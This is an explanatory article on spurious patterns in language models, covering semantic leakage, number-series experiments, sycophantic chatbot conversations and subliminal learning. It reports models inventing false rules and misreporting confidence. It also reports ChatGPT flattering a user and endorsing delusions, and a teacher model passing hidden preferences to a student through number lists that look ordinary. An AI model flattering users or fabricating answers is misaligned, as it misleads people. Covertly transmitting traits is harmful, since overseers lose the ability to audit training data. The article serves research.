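A sink can absorb a lot of weight and contribute almost nothing, because the head multiplies each weight by the token's value, and the sink's value can be small. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and "yellow" a weight of 0.05. If their values have lengths of 0.1 and 4, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.2, so "yellow" contributes more despite having a sixteenth of the weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens.

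Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined an attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that reacts to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it most of the attention weight. Otherwise, the weight goes to the marker that opens every text. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head has very little effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of all the attention in Meta's Llama 405B goes to the opening marker.

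They argue that sinks are useful because they limit how far information spreads between tokens. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text, the change altered the representations of other tokens in Gemma 7B much more if they had first removed the opening marker. Heavy attention to a meaningless symbol may therefore make stray words less influential. (Removing the marker may also disturb the model in other ways, which would exaggerate the difference.)

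Punctuation can act as a sink too. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports this in a translation model, where the tags that specify the language also acted as sinks. But some separators are useful. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that an instruction-tuned Llama model looking up an entry in a list paid 25% more attention to the right entry when line breaks rather than spaces separated the examples. *Think in Sentences* (2026) reports that models trained with a special marker at the end of each sentence performed better, and paid more attention to the marker than to ordinary punctuation. The marker has no meaning of its own, but it shows where a sentence ends. So a large weight on a symbol may reflect a sink, a useful boundary or an influential word, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

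### Measuring semantic leakage

Semantic leakage is the drift of an output towards the meaning of an unrelated cue in the prompt. Gonen and colleagues, who coined the term, wrote 109 test prompts that contain such a cue and paired each with a control prompt that does not. They ran them on 13 models from OpenAI and Meta, usually ten times at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). Each pair of answers gets a score:

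- 1 if the test answer is more similar to the cue than the control answer is
- 0 if it is less similar
- 0.5 if the two are equally similar

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. Gonen and colleagues used three measures of similarity, all of which convert two texts into lists of numbers and compare the lists. One of them, BERT-score, compares the texts token by token.

GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". Suppose the control prompt, "His favorite food is", produces "pizza", and "koalas" has a measured similarity of 0.6 to "eucalyptus leaves" and 0.2 to "pizza". This pair scores 1. Suppose six of ten pairs score 1, and three more have "pizza" as both answers and score 0.5 each. In the last pair, the test answer is "steak", which has a slightly lower measured similarity to "koalas" than "pizza" does, so the pair scores 0. The Leak-Rate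 for the prompt is (6 + 1.5 + 0)/10, or 75%.

A model that ignores the cue should score about 50%, because its test answer will be more similar to the cue about half the time. GPT-4o scored 76.9% on BERT-score. If the cue affects a share f of the answers and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is f + (1 − f)/2, so a score of 76.9% would mean that the cue affected about 54% of the answers. A slight drift towards the cue counts as much as an absurd one. Because Gonen and colleagues wrote prompts they expected to leak, the rate does not estimate how often leakage happens in ordinary use.

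The choice of measure also matters. GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was 70.4% on one of the other two measures and 85.0% on the third. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged the similarity. For Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. The automatic measures may overstate the leakage somewhat, but the human judgements also showed it.

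### Which models leak more

Instruction tuning seems to add to the leakage that base models already show. On BERT-score, Llama 3 8B had a Leak-Rate of 69.6% as a base model and 78.1% after instruction tuning. The rate also rose in the four other Llama pairs, though in one the difference was small enough to be chance.

Gonen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the second stage rewards answers that seem informative. "Eucalyptus leaves" is more specific than "pizza", and people who rate answers may prefer it. Alternatively, the second stage may concentrate the probability on fewer answers. The Llama models leaked most at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, so the leaking answer was often already the most probable one. Any training that makes the most probable answers even more probable would then raise the Leak-Rate, even if it taught the model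 no new associations.

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected small models to leak less, because they can store fewer associations. She tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the same 109 prompts. The BERT-score Leak-Rates were 69.3% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 75.2% for 1.5 billion, 83.0% for 3 billion and 74.8% for 7 billion. On 720 new prompts about colours, the smallest model again had the lowest rate (60.7%) and the 3-billion model the highest (77.4%).

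The answers suggest a different reason for the smallest model's low rate, namely that it made less use of the previous sentence. It continued "She saw a" with "tree in the yard" whether the prompt said that a house was charcoal black, emerald green or coral orange, so its low rate is not much of an improvement. The high rate of the 3-billion-parameter model comes mostly from repetition, for example when it put tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. Smilga points out that the metric also counts reasonable repetition as leakage. If the prompt says that a house was painted green and the model continues "She saw a" with "green house", it may be referring to the same house.

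### When the koalas belong to someone else

A man who likes koalas might conceivably have unusual tastes in food too. Perhaps models leak because they try to build a coherent picture of the person, and exaggerate. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this idea with 246 cues, each in three versions:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
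- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

The researchers ran the tests on nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If leakage came from the models working out what Henry is like, it should mostly disappear when the question is about Michael. But all nine models stayed well above 50% in the third version, and four of them leaked more with mismatched people than with matched ones.

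Chen and colleagues conclude that the result "rules out" the idea that leakage comes from building a profile of one person. One objection is that small models might confuse Michael with Henry and still build a profile, but of the wrong man. That confusion should make the mismatched version leak at most as much as the matched one, yet in four models it leaked more. These differences may be partly noise, but if a profile were the main cause, leakage should have dropped a lot in the mismatched version in every model. Leakage therefore doesn't require a profile of one person, though a profile might still add to it in some models.

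They then looked for the same effect in gender stereotypes, using 124 places, jobs, activities and other topics that people associate with women or men. For example, someone shops at a cosmetics store in the direct version and only walks past it in the indirect version. The model then has to say what gender the person is likely to be. For female-associated topics in the indirect version, 34.8% of the answers were female, compared with 14.2% for a control prompt in which someone was walking down the street. Across all topics, the indirect version produced 73% of the shift that the direct version did.

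Chen and colleagues found a similar result in the logits of the four base models, where they compared the probabilities of words such as "She" and "He" at the start of the next sentence. The topic multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 when the person was directly involved with it (an average log-odds shift of 0.81) and by about 1.9 when it was only nearby (an average shift of 0.66).

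Two details make the gender result somewhat weaker than it looks. First, neutral topics such as a coffee shop also shifted answers to the indirect prompts slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23, so some of the increase in female answers may come from the wording. The shift for female-associated topics was much larger, at 0.81 to 1.02. Second, some of the indirect prompts do contain evidence about gender. In one, the person sees an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers choose whom to target. In another, the person mentions a friend who works as a nurse, and people tend to have friends of their own gender. The correct likelihood ratio for these prompts is probably a little above 1, so a small shift would be justified. Walking past a shop is a better example of an unrelated cue.

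The leakage with mismatched names counts against only one version of the first explanation, in which the model infers a man's other tastes from one of them. A text that mentions koalas in one sentence is more likely than other texts to mention them, or their food, in the next, whoever that sentence is about. In a children's book, "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" might well continue with "eucalyptus" as a joke. A model that infers what kind of text it is continuing would give a higher probability to words on the same topic, and this would produce leakage with mismatched names too.

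The same reply applies to contextual entrainment. Words tend to recur within a document, so a model that predicts text well should make "Promotion" more probable after it has appeared once. Even induction heads raise the probability of words that are, on average, more likely to come next. They could be part of how the model carries out the inference, in which case the two explanations would describe the same process at different levels.

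### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

To find out whether the reason for a word matters, an experimenter would have to keep the word and remove the reason. The question about Michael's favourite food could follow each of these openings:

| Opening | Role of the cue |
|---|---|
| "Henry likes koalas." | An ordinary statement |
| "File name: lamp-koala-fern." | Part of a random identifier |
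| "A computer drew this word at random: koala. It has nothing to do with the next sentence." | A word declared to be random |

Each opening would need a second version that replaces "koala" with another word, such as "violin". The test would then measure how much more closely the answers relate to koalas after "koala" than after "violin". The two prompts would have the same length and otherwise the same wording, whereas the control prompts of Chen and colleagues leave out the first sentence.

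If models take into account why a word appears, leakage should drop sharply in the second and third rows. If the word's presence alone causes leakage, it should be roughly the same for all three openings.

But declaring a word random may not be enough. In ordinary writing, a word drawn at random often comes from a writing exercise, and the rest of the exercise uses it. A model could reasonably expect koalas after such an announcement, even if the announcement says they won't appear. Showing the model that the words are random would be more convincing. The prompt could contain fifty records, each with a random word in its identifier and a person's favourite food, and no relation between the two. A model that weighs what kind of text it is reading should learn from these records that the identifiers don't matter, so its leakage should fade as the records accumulate. Leakage that stayed the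 same after fifty records would be strong evidence for the second explanation. The identifiers should be made of words, because number tokens can also have links to animal names and so aren't the safer choice they appear to be.

Of the experiments above, those using single random words come closest to this design, and the words still had an effect. But nothing indicated that the words were accidental, and the experiments measured repetition of the same word rather than the appearance of a related one such as "eucalyptus".

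## Third explanation: the model finds a pattern because the question or the user expects one

People who ask for the rule behind a series of numbers usually believe there is one. According to the third explanation, a model supplies a false rule because its training has favoured answers that give users what they asked for, and "there is no rule" doesn't do that. The same training may lead the model to agree with a user who already believes in a pattern.

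This explanation mostly blames the second stage of training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. In a common method for this stage, human raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that the separate model scores highly. The language model can pick up any preference that the raters share. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that they prefer answers that agree with them. Both papers are summarising earlier research, and neither claim is about patterns in particular. But if raters do have these preferences, they will tend to prefer an answer that gives a neat rule for a number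 series to one that admits there is no rule, at least when they don't check the arithmetic.

This explanation is easy to test. If a model states false rules because the request calls for a rule, it should state far fewer when the request allows an answer other than a rule.

### The number-series experiment

Ishikawa and colleagues made this comparison in the study that produced the rules for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. They built 724 series of whole numbers in eight categories and showed the models the first five numbers of each:

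- 81 arithmetic series, in which each number is a fixed amount larger than the one before
- 81 geometric series, in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before
- 100 "difference" series, in which the gaps grow by a fixed amount, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22
- 262 series in three categories that follow one of these rules except for one number, which is off by one, as in 8, 10, 10, 11, 12
- 100 random series in which the numbers always increase, by random steps of 1 to 10
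- 100 random series of numbers between 1 and 99 in any order

They tested five models that were current in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a chain of thought before they answer, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 normally answer directly. In the first prompt, they asked the model to explain the regularity in one sentence. In the second, they added that the model could answer that the series was random if it found no significant regularity.

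With five models and 724 series, each prompt produced 3,620 answers, too many to check consistently by hand, so o3 also acted as the judge. It received the series, a description of how the experimenters had generated it, and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts: a correct explanation that matches how the series was generated, a correct explanation that doesn't match, an incorrect explanation, or a statement that the series is random. Both kinds of correct explanation counted as a success. Calling a series random also counted as a success, unless the series was perfectly regular.

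The table gives the averages over the five models.

| Kind of series | Success, first prompt | Success, "random" allowed | Called random, first prompt | Called random, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Geometric | 98.8% | 99.8% | – | – |
| Difference | 85.4% | 88.4% | – | – |
| Arithmetic, one error | 41.7% | 53.8% | 0% | 13.1% |
| Geometric, one error | 34.1% | 44.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
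| Difference, one error | 41.8% | 51.8% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Random, increasing | 35.4% | 56.4% | 4.8% | 36.4% |
| Random | 26.8% | 78.0% | 12.8% | 75.8% |

With the first prompt, the models succeeded on only 26.8% of the random series in the last row and gave a wrong rule for the other 73.2%. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut the wrong rules to 22.0%, almost entirely because the models now called most of these series random.

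The averages for regular series, in the top three rows, stayed the same or rose slightly. If the hint had only made the models answer "random" more often, they would have called some of the regular series random too. So most of the models could tell a simple rule from noise, but with the first prompt they usually didn't say when a series was random. This is the best evidence for the third explanation.

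The effect was largest in the models that answer directly. Llama 3.3 gave a wrong rule for all 100 random series when it was asked only for the regularity, and for 14 when it could answer "random". The number of wrong rules fell from 92 to 17 for GPT-4.1, from 48 to 6 for o3, and from 57 to 3 for o4-mini.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, giving 69 wrong rules with the first prompt and 70 with the second. It called 30 of the random series random instead of 17, but none of its rules fitted the numbers, whereas up to 14 had with the first prompt, so its success rate hardly changed. It even called slightly fewer of the increasing random series random than before. Ishikawa and colleagues don't explain this. A lack of ability seems unlikely, since with the first prompt Gemini was the best of the five models at describing series with one wrong number. Perhaps the opening of the second prompt,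 which still asks for an explanation of the regularity, affected its answers more than the new option did. The average of 78.0% doesn't describe any of the models well, because four of them scored 83% or more and Gemini scored 30%.

### Errors that remained when "random" was allowed

On series with one wrong number, the second prompt helped much less. Success rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in each of the three categories and stayed close to 50%. Even this overstates the improvement, because most of the gain came from answers that called the series random. The scoring accepts such answers, although "random" is a poor description of a series like 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. For example, o4-mini gave this answer for 59 of the 100 difference series with an error. Without these answers, the models described slightly fewer of the series correctly than before.

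A good answer gives both the rule and the exception. For example, Gemini said that 1, −5, 25, −125, 626 follows the powers of −5, except that the fifth number is one too large. Bad answers typically give only the rule. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each number is eight more than the one before, although the last is only seven more.

This mistake differs from inventing a rule for random numbers, because adding eight does account for four of the five numbers. "Add eight, with a slip at the end" is a sensible guess about how the series was made, but the model left out the slip. GPT-4 made a similar error when it decoded "chanted" as "changed". In both cases, a more familiar text replaced what was in the input. The first explanation covers such errors better than the third, since the request gives the model no reason to ignore a number.

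Random series that always increase, such as 17, 25, 33, 43, 50, look fairly orderly. When the models were free to answer "random", they still gave a wrong rule for 43.6% of these series, twice the rate for random numbers in any order. Removing the demand for an answer helped less where the numbers looked more regular. If that demand were the only cause of false rules, removing it should have helped about equally in both categories, so the apparent regularity must also contribute.

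Some errors were failures of skill, since the model gave a wrong pattern when the series had a real one. GPT-4.1 explained only 36% of the ordinary difference series correctly. For 9, 14, 23, 36, 53, its answer was that the gaps are consecutive prime numbers. The gaps are 5, 9, 13 and 17, which grow by four each time, and 9 isn't prime. The second prompt raised its score on these series only to 45%.

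### When o3 judged its own rules

o3 was both a participant and the judge, and with the first prompt it accepted only 52 of its own 100 explanations of random series. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognised them as incorrect.

The figure is worse than it sounds, because 28 of o3's answers said that the series was random. The other 72 gave rules, and the judge accepted at most 24 of them. In one rejected rule, for the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 said that each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. Reversing 54 gives 45, and 45 + 29 is 74. But reversing 74 gives 47, and 47 − 29 is 18, not 24.

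Still, the experiment can't show that o3 recognised these errors while writing the rules. It judged each rule in a separate run, where it was told to assess one finished rule and that the numbers were random. It had neither the instruction nor that information when it wrote the rule, and checking a rule is easier than finding one. We can conclude from the 52 only that o3 was able to catch most of these errors. It may never have checked the rules while writing them, or it may have checked them, seen that they failed, and answered anyway. OpenAI doesn't show users o3's full chain of thought, so outsiders can't read it to find out.

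The second prompt, which allowed o3 to answer "random", provides better evidence. o3's wrong rules fell from 48 to 6. The numbers were the same and no separate judge helped it, so in most of those cases o3 must have been able to tell while answering that it had no good rule. This supports the claim that it sometimes gave a rule because the request left no obvious alternative.

Both o3 and o4-mini based some of their rules on atomic numbers, tarot cards, the piano, football players, the Bible and telephone country codes, and the resulting explanations did not fit the series. Every number from 1 to 99 is the atomic number of an element, so any series in the experiment's random category can be read as a list of elements. For example, 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 gives helium, arsenic, fluorine, manganese and antimony. This reading gives each number a meaning, but explaining why these five elements come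 in this order is as hard as the original question. A model that knows many numbered lists has many such readings to try, so without a strict check at the end, more knowledge can produce more spurious patterns.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The first prompt could fairly be called a trick question. It asks for "the regularity", and a person who had to answer in one sentence would probably offer something as well. The 26.8% therefore measures how models respond to a false assumption in a question, and is only weak evidence of what they find in numbers when nobody has suggested a pattern. This is fully consistent with the third explanation. The problem can still do harm, because people who suspect a pattern often ask what it is without first asking whether there is one.

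The second prompt is also leading, because it begins by asking for the regularity even though it suggests "random" as an answer. "Does this series follow a rule?" would be more neutral, but Ishikawa and colleagues didn't try it.

Another objection is that every series in the experiment has a rule of some kind, because a polynomial can fit any five numbers. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, the simplest such polynomial gives −68 as the sixth number, while Gemini's rule gives 81.

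But this objection doesn't excuse the failed answers. The models could have passed by giving the polynomial, but they mostly gave rules that contradict the numbers. The objection casts more doubt on the successes, because a rule that passes may have very little content. For 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, Gemini said that each number comes from adding an amount from a repeating cycle of four steps. Any five numbers have four gaps between them, so this description fits every series in the experiment. Ishikawa and colleagues marked the answer as correct, and so did o3.

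Sometimes a passing rule describes a real coincidence. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 produced the rule that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, while the second and fourth rise by 24. The part about the second and fourth numbers is empty, since any two numbers differ by some amount. The rest is more striking, because three random numbers between 1 and 99 are evenly spaced in their given order only about once in 200 times. But in 100 random series, the chance of this happening at least once at those positions is roughly 40%.

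The choice of judge is another weakness. Before the main experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues marked 21 answers themselves and compared their marks with those of all five models. The best model, o3, disagreed with them only once on whether an answer was acceptable at all. But with a sample this small, its true error rate could be as high as about 24%. They had also picked the 21 answers by hand and left out vague ones.

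The one disagreement was over the series 85, 1, 3, 34, 1. Gemini's rule was that the numbers after 85 cycle through the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers, which are 1, 3 and 34. (The Fibonacci series starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it.) The rule is contrived but fits, so o3 was wrong to reject it. A judge told that a series is random may be too quick to reject any rule for it, which would inflate the number of failures.

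The main finding still holds because it doesn't depend on the judge's arithmetic. The share of statements that a series is random rose from 12.8% to 75.8%, and such statements are easy to recognise. The exact failure rates are less certain.

The models in the study are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. The closest is HYDRA, a later test by a group that includes Masato Todo, one of the researchers behind the number series. In HYDRA, models propose a hypothesis about a described situation and a way to check it. Six models gave acceptable pairs in 74.3% to 90.3% of cases. Since HYDRA contains no random series and uses language models for every step, including the marking, it doesn't show whether the newer models would still invent rules for random numbers.

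### Why guessing can be the best strategy

The habit may come from the way models are graded as well as from raters' preferences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing, just as many school exams reward a pupil who leaves no question blank. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

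Their argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose a test asks for the rule behind a series, and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of matching the answer key. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing.

- Expected score for guessing: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05
- Expected score for "I don't know": 0

On a hundred such questions, the guesser can expect to score five points and make about 95 false statements, while the honest model scores zero. Guessing would still have the higher expected score if the chance of being right were one in a thousand. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

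They looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may give some credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer with made-up facts. A company that wants to rank high therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score is:

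p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. The guess with a 5% chance of being right now has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it is still worth giving.

Kalai and colleagues write mainly about made-up facts and didn't test whether models find patterns in noise, but their argument carries over fairly well to number series. Unlike "I don't know", "this series is random" is a claim about the series, and an exam that included random series could give it full marks. The series in puzzle books and school exams nearly always have a rule, though, so either answer would rarely if ever earn a point there. Training on such exercises would therefore reward a model for producing a rule, but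 not for saying that it couldn't find one.

The calculation gives the best strategy for a test, but real training may or may not lead models to adopt it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that the second stage of training reduces certain errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which are often spurious patterns themselves.

Instruction-tuned models show more semantic leakage than base models on prompts like the colour and koala ones. But all five models in the number-series experiment had been instruction-tuned, so we don't know whether the tuning made them more inclined to invent rules. Comparing them with their base versions would help to answer this.

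The comparison matters because the first explanation can also account for the effect of the second prompt. A prompt that mentions random series suggests text in which some series have no rule, so a model that only predicts text should adjust its answer to fit. A base model would then behave much like the five models in the study. If the third explanation is right, a base model should invent fewer rules than its instruction-tuned version.

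Another way to separate the two explanations would be to still ask for the regularity, but not mention randomness, and add the penalty for mistakes that Kalai and colleagues suggest. The penalty makes guessing less attractive without indicating whether the series has a rule. If it reduced the number of false rules as much as the permission to answer "random" did, that would favour an explanation based on rewards.

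### Users who bring their own pattern

In the number-series experiment, the request implied only that some rule existed. A user may also have a particular pattern in mind. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that August that the chatbot praised his remarks about numbers, and that within three weeks he believed he and the chatbot had founded a new branch of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

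*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines such conversations. The Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They defined 28 kinds of message, such as praise for the user's ideas, and used a Gemini model to label each message with the kinds that applied. In a check on 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of the human coders 77.9% of the time.

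Averaged over the users, 65% of the chatbots' messages contained praise or encouragement, and 29.4% endorsed a belief that is impossible or extremely implausible. The users endorsed such beliefs in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the ideas in 37.5% of their messages, but this figure is doubtful because human coders confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages they checked that the model had flagged.

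Chatbots explained away contrary evidence in only 2.7% of their messages, but doing so could cause a lot of harm. In one example, a test of a user's idea failed to find a factor of a number. The chatbot replied that this didn't make the idea wrong, since it and the user were still in "Phase 1" of verification.

These rates don't measure how common such conversations are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot and dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which found delusions in 102 of 185 reports, has the same limitation because it also started from reports of harm. The logs don't show whether the chatbot endorsed a strange belief because the user wanted agreement or the user got the belief from the chatbot. One participant came to believe they could see into the future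 after the chatbot gave an erroneous explanation of physics.

*DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had reported such spirals and had current models write the next reply. The models still showed the behaviours associated with the spirals. This fits the third explanation, since each conversation contains a user who wants agreement. It also fits the first, because each conversation contains a chatbot that has been agreeing for many turns, and a model that continues the text in the same way would keep agreeing. Removing the chatbot's earlier replies would show how much of the agreement is a response to the user.

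## Fourth explanation: some symbols that look meaningless carry information for the model

A particular model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, may link a number such as 087 to the word "owl", even though a person would see no connection. According to the fourth explanation, some responses to apparently meaningless symbols come from such links and are therefore regular rather than random.

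If this explanation is right, a link between a symbol and an answer in one model's weights should push that model's answer in the same direction every time, but have a different effect, or none, in a model with other weights. Noise would push the answer in different directions from run to run. An association from ordinary writing, like the one between yellow and school buses, should appear in most models, because they learn from much the same text.

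### Teaching a preference with lists of numbers

Most of the evidence comes from training experiments. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pick up another's favourite animal from lists of numbers. In the version that van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) ran for *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, the experiment has six steps:

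1. The researchers make a "teacher" by giving an ordinary model a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's text) such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. They show the teacher the start of a number list and ask for up to ten more numbers between 0 and 999. They do this 30,000 times.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
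4. They train a "student" on these lists. The student is a fresh copy of the same ordinary model and never sees the system prompt.
5. They train a control student in the same way, on lists that the ordinary model wrote without the owl prompt.
6. They ask both students for their favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher given a cat prompt. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A student trained on the cat teacher's number lists did so in 91.1%, and a control student trained on other number lists in 2.9%. Something in the cat teacher's lists therefore creates the preference for cats. The effect was weaker with more meaningful text. A student trained on the teacher's answers to medical questions named the cat only 34.3% of the time.

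The lists don't look unusual. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the lists from a teacher with a panda prompt apart from the control lists. Given one of each, the classifier would pick the teacher's list about 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Both sets had the same peaks at numbers such as 123 and 678.

A signal this faint in one list can still be clear across ten thousand. As an invented example, suppose a particular number makes up 1.0% of the entries in the control lists and 1.2% in the teacher's. Seeing it once favors the teacher by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. But 10,000 lists of ten contain 100,000 entries, so the number should appear about 1,000 times in the control lists and 1,200 times in the teacher's. Chance variation in each count is only about 30 either way, so training can pick up the difference of 200.

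A single prompt gives a model much less information than training does. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also asked other models to judge the lists, and put lists in a model's context instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the animal. Subliminal learning is therefore limited evidence about spurious patterns, which arise while a model reads its input with its weights fixed.

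The results also vary with the model and the teacher's prompt. Training Qwen on lists from a teacher with a Trump prompt raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump to 78%, compared with about 0.06% in the control student. But lists from teachers with elephant, dog and tiger prompts made Qwen less likely to name those animals, and Ministral, a model of similar size, hardly changed. So the lists carry information, but we can't assume that it will affect every model or always make the teacher's favourite a more likely answer.

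### Why teacher and student need similar weights

An experiment by Li and colleagues with a much smaller network shows the role of the starting weights more clearly. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, which changed its extra outputs only as a side effect. They then trained a student to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. A student that started from the same weights as the teacher recognised 75% of handwritten digits, although it had never seen one in training. A student that started from different weights recognised 9.5%, about what guessing would give.

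To see why, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its tendency to name the owl as its favourite grows with 2a + b, and its tendency to write 087 grows with a + b. A small training step towards naming the owl changes the teacher's weights in proportion to their influence, say by +0.2 for a and +0.1 for b, which also raises its tendency to write 087 by 0.3. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to write 087 more often. This raises both weights equally, say by 0.1 each, so its tendency to name the owl also rises by 0.3.

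In a student with different weights, the tendency to write 087 might grow with a − 3b. The same lists would then raise a by 0.1 and lower b by 0.3, and the student's tendency to name the owl would fall by 0.1.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, outline the argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs that the student copies. The student's first training step is then proportional to

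JᵀJΔ

and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student's first step never moves the student away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the copied outputs. Both models need the same starting weights because otherwise the student has a different J, and the overlap is no longer a square.

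The proof covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured the later steps in a similar digit experiment. The student's updates pointed in a helpful direction 78% of the time, but their average alignment with that direction was only 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. This slight alignment was enough to bring the student to 55% accuracy on average.

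Identical starting weights greatly help subliminal learning in language models, but they aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models and trained about 1,000 to 26,000 students for each kind of teacher-student pairing. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19% of the students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

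Tang and colleagues also found that the order of the numbers mattered surprisingly little in some models. They counted how often the teacher started its answers with each number, then drew random lists of numbers with those frequencies. In three small Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier work on instruction-tuned models also found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

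### Whether the link has a meaning

If models with unrelated weights share a few links between numbers and animals, the links may come from training text they have in common. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of a model that writes more nines when given a cat prompt, because people say that cats have nine lives. Such a link would be an ordinary association, and the fourth explanation would add little to the second.

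Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link depends on learned associations or on accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken a link that depends on learned associations, but strengthen one that comes from accidental connections, because it creates more of them. With noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the explanation based on accidental connections. But noise might also make a model easier to change by any kind of training, and Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that accidental connections are the whole cause.

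They also suggest that the teacher turns prompts into numbers almost at random, so a tiger prompt and a lion prompt need not produce similar lists. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It compared 30 traits and found that related traits tend to transfer together, in clusters that recur across models, although the effect of any single trait varied widely.

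Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account that could reconcile the two results. A prompt about cats shifts the model's internal representations in a direction they call a steering vector. This direction has a meaning, since adding it to an unprompted model makes that model favour cats. It also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that depend on the model's particular weights. A student that learns to reproduce these changes also learns the direction, and therefore the preference for cats. Similar animals could then have similar directions even though the numbers are arbitrary.

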